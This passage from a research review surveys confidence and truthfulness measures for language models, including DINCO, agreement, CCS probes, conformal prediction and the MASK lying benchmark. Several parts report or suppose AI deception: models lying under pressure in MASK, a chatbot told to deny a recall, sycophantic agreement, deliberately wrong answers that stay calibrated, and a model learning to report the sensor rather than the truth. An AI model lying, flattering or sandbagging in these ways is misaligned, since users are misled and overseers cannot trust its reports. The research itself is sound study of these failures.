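Averaged over the models, DINCO lowered the ECE by 0.077 on TriviaQA and 0.092 on SimpleQA compared with token probability, the best baseline, and it ranked answers better on TriviaQA but not on SimpleQA. The text-only version had a low average ECE on SimpleQA but ranked answers much worse than plain agreement did. Agreement is therefore the better way to find errors when token probabilities aren't available.

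Combining confidence signals doesn't always help. Weighting each sampled answer by P(True) gave a lower AUROC than unweighted agreement for all four models tested on TriviaQA. For Qwen3-1.7B, AUROC fell from 0.780 to 0.559.

### Cost, access and open-ended answers

| | Model calls per question | Access | Open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-level confidence | 1 | Token probabilities | Mixes doubt about wording with doubt about facts |
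| Stated confidence | 1 | Text | Works, but one figure may cover many claims |
| P(True) | 2 | Token probabilities, or repeated verdicts | Can check each claim separately |
| Sample agreement | Often 10 to 40 | Text | Needs a way to match meanings |
| Perturbation agreement | One or more per wording, plus the rewording | Text | Needs a way to match meanings |
| DINCO | About 10, plus the entailment model | Token probabilities for the best results | Generates alternatives to each claim |

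Sampling takes the most compute for models that reason at length. Mallappa's MATH-500 chains averaged 3,761 tokens, so 16 of them took about 60,000 tokens per problem. Fewer samples are often enough. Lyu and colleagues saw notable improvements with three to five, and in a simulation by Ding, stopping once the answers agreed reduced the number of samples from 50 to an average of 19.8 with the same error rate. At half the full compute, Mallappa got 90.0% accuracy by sampling fewer chains and at most 88.4% by stopping low-confidence chains early.

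Asking the model to state its confidence in each sample adds little computation. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) measures both agreement and stated confidence from the same samples, averaging the stated confidence of those that gave the majority answer.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin also tested biographies, splitting each into separate claims. DINCO had a much lower ECE than agreement with Qwen3-8B (0.076 against 0.162), but only a slightly lower one with Gemma 3 4B (0.172 against 0.197). DINCO depends heavily on its entailment model, even for short answers. Removing it raised the ECE of the normalised confidence from 0.171 to 0.358 for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA.

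### Which rankings hold

The most consistent result is that a single stated percentage is worse at separating right answers from wrong ones than agreement or well-measured token probabilities. This holds for short factual questions in both comparisons above, and Xiong and colleagues found a much larger gap on GSM8K. Exceptions include some of the reasoning models that Kumaran tested, for which the stated rating did better than the token score.

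For short answers without written reasoning, token probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones about as well as agreement among ten samples, with roughly a tenth of the computation. Agreement is usually the better signal when the model writes out its reasoning first. The best direct evidence for this shift comes from questions about images, but the proposed cause should apply equally to text, and Lyu and colleagues' results also suggest the shift.

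P(True) ranks differently depending on the task and model, with an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.83 in these comparisons. Rankings by ECE also vary, because they depend on how a score's level compares with the model's accuracy. Kim and Kang's token scores were too low after a bare question and too high after the original prompt, so which prompt gave the better ECE depended largely on whether the model was right more or less than half the time.

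None of these signals reliably catches a wrong answer that the model both repeats and rates highly. If a model asked for Australia's capital were as confident in Sydney as it should be in Canberra, DINCO would give Sydney the same high score. The comparisons also leave out most current commercial models, whose developers often don't release the token probabilities that the comparisons require.

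## What agreement and calibration can certify about truthfulness

A model may repeat a wrong answer with high confidence because it learned a common mistake, or because somebody instructed it to mislead the user. The answers can look identical, but the first problem calls for better information and the second for a more honest model. It therefore helps to separate four claims: that the answer is stable, that the model believes it, that the model is reporting what it believes, and that the answer is true.

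### Four claims about an answer

Researchers dispute whether language models have beliefs in the human sense. We need only a modest definition here, under which a model believes that Canberra is Australia's capital if it relies on this whenever it matters, for example when someone asks which city to visit to see the national parliament.

Suppose a shop instructs its chatbot to tell customers that a certain heater has never been recalled. The chatbot repeats this in every sample and under every rewording of the question. Without that instruction, the same model correctly describes the recall. The chatbot's answer is therefore consistent even though it is false and the model does not believe it.

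Suppose a model agrees with whatever its users say. A user says that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and the model agrees. It also believes this, but it would have agreed just as readily if the user had said Sydney, so it isn't reporting its belief.

Finally, bulls can barely distinguish red and react to the movement of the cape, but many people think the colour enrages them. A model that learned this misconception from its training data will repeat it however the question is worded, and will warn a farmer not to wear red. The model believes the claim, so its answers are honest as well as consistent, even though they are wrong.

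| | Stable | Believed | Reported | True |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The heater has never been recalled" | Yes | No | No | No |
| "Canberra", because the user said so | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Red enrages bulls" | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Calibration doesn't establish honesty either. If a model knows the answers to 100 questions, deliberately gets 30 of them wrong and states 70% confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated.

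### Testing honesty against belief

Agreement between answers is more useful as evidence of belief than as evidence of truth. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses agreement as evidence of belief to measure how often models lie. It has 1,500 examples, each built around a question with a known answer, such as what the US poverty rate was in 2020. A "pressure prompt" gives the model a reason to say something false, for instance in a press statement.

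The researchers ask the model about the same fact three times in neutral terms to find out what it believes. For yes-or-no facts, they add two indirect questions. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief, so its statement under pressure can't count as a lie. Another language model extracts any definite value from each reply, and a program compares the values. The model lies if its statement under pressure $S$ differs from its belief $B$ ($S \neq B$), and it is inaccurate if its belief differs from the truth $T$ ($B \neq T$).

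The lying rate ranged from 26.6% of examples for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2, with GPT-4o at 44.5%. These models date from early 2025 or before. Many of the most capable ones had accurate beliefs on over 70% of examples, so they often gave false answers when they could have given correct ones.

Two checks suggest that MASK detects something like lying. Hand labels on 150 examples matched the automatic verdicts 86.4% of the time. Ren and colleagues also asked GPT-4o afterwards, in a way meant to remove the pressure, whether it had told the truth, and its replies matched MASK's verdict in 83.6% of cases.

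Across 27 models, those trained with more computation were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Part of the decline in honesty may come from the scoring. An answer can count as a lie only if the model has a recorded belief, which requires consistent answers to neutral prompts, and larger models gave these more often. Suppose a small model has a belief on half the examples and lies on 60% of those, while a large one has a belief on 90% and lies on half of those. The small model's lying rate is 30% and the large one's is 45%, even though the large one lies less often when it has a belief. A lying rate that leaves out the examples without a belief, which Ren and colleagues also use, is therefore better for comparing models of different sizes.

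MASK also includes prompts that test whether a model stands by a falsehood it has already told, a category that *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists as "Doubling Down". A model that does so is consistent within the conversation, so the neutral questions are needed to expose the falsehood.

MASK assumes that models answer neutral questions honestly. If training has taught a model to deny something in every context, its neutral answers will match its answers under pressure, and MASK will record the denial as an honest belief.

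### Why feedback on answers can't guarantee honesty

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that rewarding only correct answers during training can't guarantee an honest model, even if the feedback is never mistaken.

Suppose developers train a model to report the temperature and check its answers against a thermometer that works throughout training. The model could learn to report its best estimate of the temperature, or to report what it predicts the thermometer will show. Both models would give the same answers during training and so get the same rewards. If the thermometer later sticks at 0°C on a summer day, the honest model reports 25°C and the other reports 0°C. The same can happen with human graders, because a model can learn to give answers that people would judge true, even when they are false.

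The theorem assumes that the training method has no other tendency to favour one capable model over another, and it doesn't imply that a dishonest model is the likely result. It covers only feedback that depends on what the model does, so methods that examine the model's internal state might do better.

### Searching for truth inside a model

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to find what a model knows without trusting its answers or using labels. A statement and its negation can't both be true, and one of them must be. Burns, Ye and colleagues reasoned that few features other than truth have this structure, so their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for something in the model's activations that does.

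It starts with a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and makes two texts from it, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". The program records the model's activations for each text. It then subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts, so that the final word itself no longer separates them. Next, it fits a probe that gives each text a probability of being true, $p^+$ for "Yes" and $p^-$ for "No". The fitting minimizes the average of

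$$L = \bigl[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\bigr]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from giving 50% to everything. With $p^+ = 0.9$ and $p^- = 0.1$, the loss is 0.01. With both at 0.5 it is 0.25, and with both at 0.9 it is 1.45.

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets of two-option questions. Averaged over five models, it was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one option. A probe trained on labelled answers reached 83.7%. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions in front of the real ones, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS on the same model stayed accurate (82.1% before and 83.8% after). This is the result one would hope for from a method meant to detect information inside a model that its answers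 may not reflect.

However, swapping $p^+$ and $p^-$ leaves the loss unchanged, so the method alone can't tell truth from falsehood. In their tests, Burns and colleagues used whichever reading gave the higher accuracy, which requires a few labels. They also suggested using statements joined with "and" to decide without labels.

### Other features that satisfy the same constraint

The swap is only the simplest case of a larger problem. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that *any* yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy the CCS constraint perfectly. (Farquhar also led the later work on semantic entropy.) Let $h$ be 1 for questions with an even number of letters and 0 for the others, and set $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$. Then

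$$L = \bigl[h - (1 - (1 - h))\bigr]^2 + \min(h, 1-h)^2 = 0$$

The probabilities for "Yes" and "No" always add up to 1 and are never uncertain, but they are unrelated to the answers. Another theorem shows that any probe can be converted into one that sorts the questions in any chosen way and has the same loss, using a slightly corrected form of the loss.

These theorems show that such probes exist, but not that CCS will find them. A simple probe can detect only properties that the activations represent clearly, and truth might be the clearest. So Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments to see which property CCS finds.

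One experiment used film reviews that a model had to classify as positive or negative, with "Banana" or "Shed" added at random to the end of each prompt. With the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, CCS classified the reviews no better than chance. Many of its probes instead identified the added word perfectly.

In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice, an expert whom everyone copies, and stated her opinion of the review, which was chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than whether the review was positive. A model further trained to follow instructions showed the same pattern clearly only when the prompt stated her opinion several times.

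In another experiment, Alice never gave an opinion on the text in question. Earlier examples showed her answering correctly except on texts about companies, where she answered wrongly on purpose because she dislikes capitalism. For texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes then gave the wrong answer Alice would have given, while performing fairly well on other topics. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting values.

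A probe trained on labelled answers worked well in all these experiments, so the activations did contain the right answers, but consistency wasn't enough to pick them out. Consistency may not even explain CCS's original success. Farquhar and colleagues found that principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the direction in which data vary most, made similar predictions to CCS even though it ignores the consistency constraint.

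### Defences and later methods

A year before these experiments, Burns had argued that only a few features in a model would behave like truth, so one could list them all and work out which was the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect many. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text, and each set of beliefs may be as consistent as the model's own. Stricter consistency tests would remove "Banana" and "Shed" but might not remove Alice's opinion. The researchers concede, though, that their probes may not have tracked Alice's beliefs. When she stated her opinion, a probe that only checked whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice would have given the same results.

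Another defence is to remove distracting features before fitting the probe. The method in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) sorts the activations into clusters and then subtracts each cluster's average. If the reviews that Alice likes form one cluster and those she dislikes form another, this should remove much of the difference between the two groups.

Later methods use more of the model's knowledge than the rule about negation does. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes one that searches for labels that don't contradict one another, where the model can predict each label from the others. Training on these labels can work as well as training on correct ones, at least with small training sets. But the method fails when the labels depend on a concept that the model is unlikely to apply on its own. In one test, the researchers defined the better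 of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, and the method was no more accurate than guessing.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains theoretically why methods like this can work. They favour answers that have high joint probability under the pretrained model, and they succeed when the model's probabilities already closely approximate the process that produces the correct answers. This resembles the condition under which agreement equals accuracy. If the model assigns a misconception a higher probability than the truth, making the answers more coherent could spread the misconception to related questions.

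Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested methods that use no labels, and others that learn from easy labelled questions, on harder data. One dataset had statements by politicians and commentators, labelled independently for accuracy and political leaning. Most methods picked up the political leaning even when the prompt asked about accuracy. Other datasets had mostly correct examples, or mixed maths problems with political opinions that have no right answer. No method worked reliably on any of these challenges, and combining methods helped only partly.

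So the 2023 objection still holds. Consistency can narrow the candidates for what a model believes, but choosing among those that remain requires either some correct labels or a reason to expect truth to be the most prominent candidate.

### What a certified vote guarantees

Some methods in this field have mathematical guarantees, but these guarantees cover less than their names suggest. For majority voting, the guarantee is only that the vote has found the model's most probable answer, which may be false.

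Suppose a model's most probable answer has probability $p_1$, the next has $p_2$, and there are $m$ possible answers. If a program draws $k$ answers, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives

$$\Pr(\text{the vote picks another answer}) \le (m-1)\,e^{-k(p_1 - p_2)^2/2}$$

If a model asked for Australia's capital outputs Sydney 60% of the time and Canberra, the correct answer, 40% of the time, a majority vote over 200 samples has at most about a 1.8% chance of picking Canberra. With 500 samples, the chance is less than 0.01%.

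We don't know $p_1$ and $p_2$ in advance, but we can also use the votes to judge whether an answer is the model's most probable one. An answer with a probability of one half or less would win 35 or more of 50 votes at most about 0.3% of the time. An answer that wins that many therefore very likely has a probability above one half, which would make it the most probable.

The guarantee requires independent samples from the same model, prompt and settings, and a reliable way to tell which answers match. The number of samples must also be fixed beforehand, because stopping as soon as one answer is far enough ahead makes it more likely that the lead is due to luck. Stricter bounds allow for early stopping. A certificate for one prompt doesn't apply to another, so it wouldn't rule out changes like those Zhang and colleagues found in GPT-4.1 mini, whose winning answer sometimes changed between runs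 after nearly unanimous votes.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction does give a guarantee about correct answers, because it uses some. A developer collects $n$ questions with known answers and scores how badly each correct answer fits the model's output, for example by 1 minus the probability the model gave it. To allow an error rate of $\alpha$, she sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes as her threshold the one in position

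$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. For a new question, the program outputs every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold. The set it outputs then contains the correct answer with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$.

With 99 labelled questions and an error rate of 10%, the threshold is the 90th-lowest score. Suppose it is 0.85. If the model gives Canberra 70%, Sydney 20% and Melbourne 10%, their scores are 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9, so the program outputs Canberra and Sydney.

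The proof assumes only exchangeability, meaning that the labelled questions and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new question's score is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, but a poor model's sets have to be larger.

Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) applied conformal correction to numerical ranges in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*. They asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to estimate statistics such as the share of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes, and to give a range for each that should contain the true value 95% of the time. The ranges contained it only 9% to 44% of the time. After correction, the ranges for most groups of answers contained it close to 95% of the time.

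The correction can make the ranges very wide. Hobor and colleagues scored each error by dividing it by the width of the model's own range. They calibrated on 30 of the 100 questions in each dataset. With 30 scores and a 95% target, the threshold is the highest score, so one very bad miss widens every range. If that miss was four times the width of the model's range, a range of 15% to 21% around an estimate of 18% becomes −6% to 42%. With fewer than 19 scores, no finite range can guarantee 95% coverage, but Hobor and colleagues flagged only groups with fewer than 15.

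The guarantee is also an average over all questions. Suppose that 90% of the labelled questions are easy and 10% are hard, and that the sets contain the correct answer for 95% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones. The average is 90%, which meets the guarantee, even though the sets miss the correct answer for more than half of the hard questions.

The guarantee can fail when the mix of questions changes. In the same example, if half of the users' questions are hard, the sets contain the correct answer only 70% of the time, and if all of them are hard, 45%. The model and threshold haven't changed, but the new questions no longer resemble the labelled ones, so exchangeability fails. This failure may not be visible in the model's output. A developer who can recognize hard questions could calibrate on them separately, but she would need correct answers to enough of them.

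The labels matter too. If the people who wrote the answer key believe that red enrages bulls, the guarantee covers that answer.

### Why calibrated models still make false statements

Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved in 2023 that a calibrated pretrained model must make false statements about certain facts, even if its training data contain no errors.

Their result concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which a model can't work out from anything else it has learned. Suppose each training document states one person's birthday, and 20% of the documents state a birthday that appears nowhere else in the data. A statistical rule that goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good then predicts that about 20% of new documents will state birthdays that the training data didn't contain.

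Calibration here means that, among texts to which the model gives similar probabilities, the total probability matches how often such texts really occur. A calibrated model must therefore give about 20% of its probability to birthdays it has never seen. It has no way to tell the correct date from the 364 others, so nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements. Roughly, the theorem is

$$\text{false statements} \;\ge\; \text{facts seen once} - \text{miscalibration} - \text{small terms}$$

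where each of the first three quantities is a share between 0 and 1. The small terms shrink as the training data grow and as plausible falsehoods outnumber the facts.

A model could avoid these errors by only repeating birthdays from its training data. It would then be miscalibrated, because it would give no probability to the 20% of documents that state new ones. The theorem allows this, and post-training that doesn't reward guessing can push a model in that direction. The theorem also doesn't require such errors about facts that appear many times in the data, or about arithmetic, which follows rules.

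The theorem also doesn't apply to the calibration of stated confidence. A model that replies "I don't know" when asked for an unfamiliar birthday makes no false statement, and neither does one that names a date and adds that it has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Both can be perfectly calibrated in their stated confidence, which is what matters to someone reading a percentage next to an answer.

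### How people read a confidence display

People may not read a chatbot's confidence percentage as its designers intend. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 about mock-ups of a chatbot that displayed its confidence. Some took a percentage to mean the chance that the response was correct. Others took it to mean the share of the response that was correct, or how closely the response followed its source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

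These readings lead to different behaviour. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) recommends using confidence to decide which answers to check against outside sources, and one interviewee described using it this way. Someone who reads "85%" as "already checked" will skip that check.

Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment in June 2025, which they published in October 2026. The participants were 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Each saw one question and a chatbot's response to it. The question was about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Half of the response types were wrong, including a starting dose five times too high. Some participants saw only the question and response, while others also saw sources or a high or low confidence level, such as "85%" or "30%".

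On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the accuracy of responses displayed with high confidence at 3.77 on average and those displayed with low confidence at 3.62. The effect of the display was detectable but small, and participants rated even low-confidence responses well above the middle of the scale on average. They also barely distinguished correct responses from incorrect ones, rating them 3.78 and 3.63 respectively.

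Once people learned whether the response was correct, the type of indicator no longer had a detectable effect on their trust in the chatbot. Trust rose by 0.45 points when the response was correct and fell by 1.42 points when it was wrong.

Confidence displays can improve people's decisions when the scores help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* reports a study in which 184 people solved logic puzzles with advice from an AI system, and well-calibrated confidence scores improved the accuracy of their decisions by 20%. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, correct and incorrect responses were equally likely to come with high confidence, so even participants who understood the display perfectly could not have used it to tell which answers were right.
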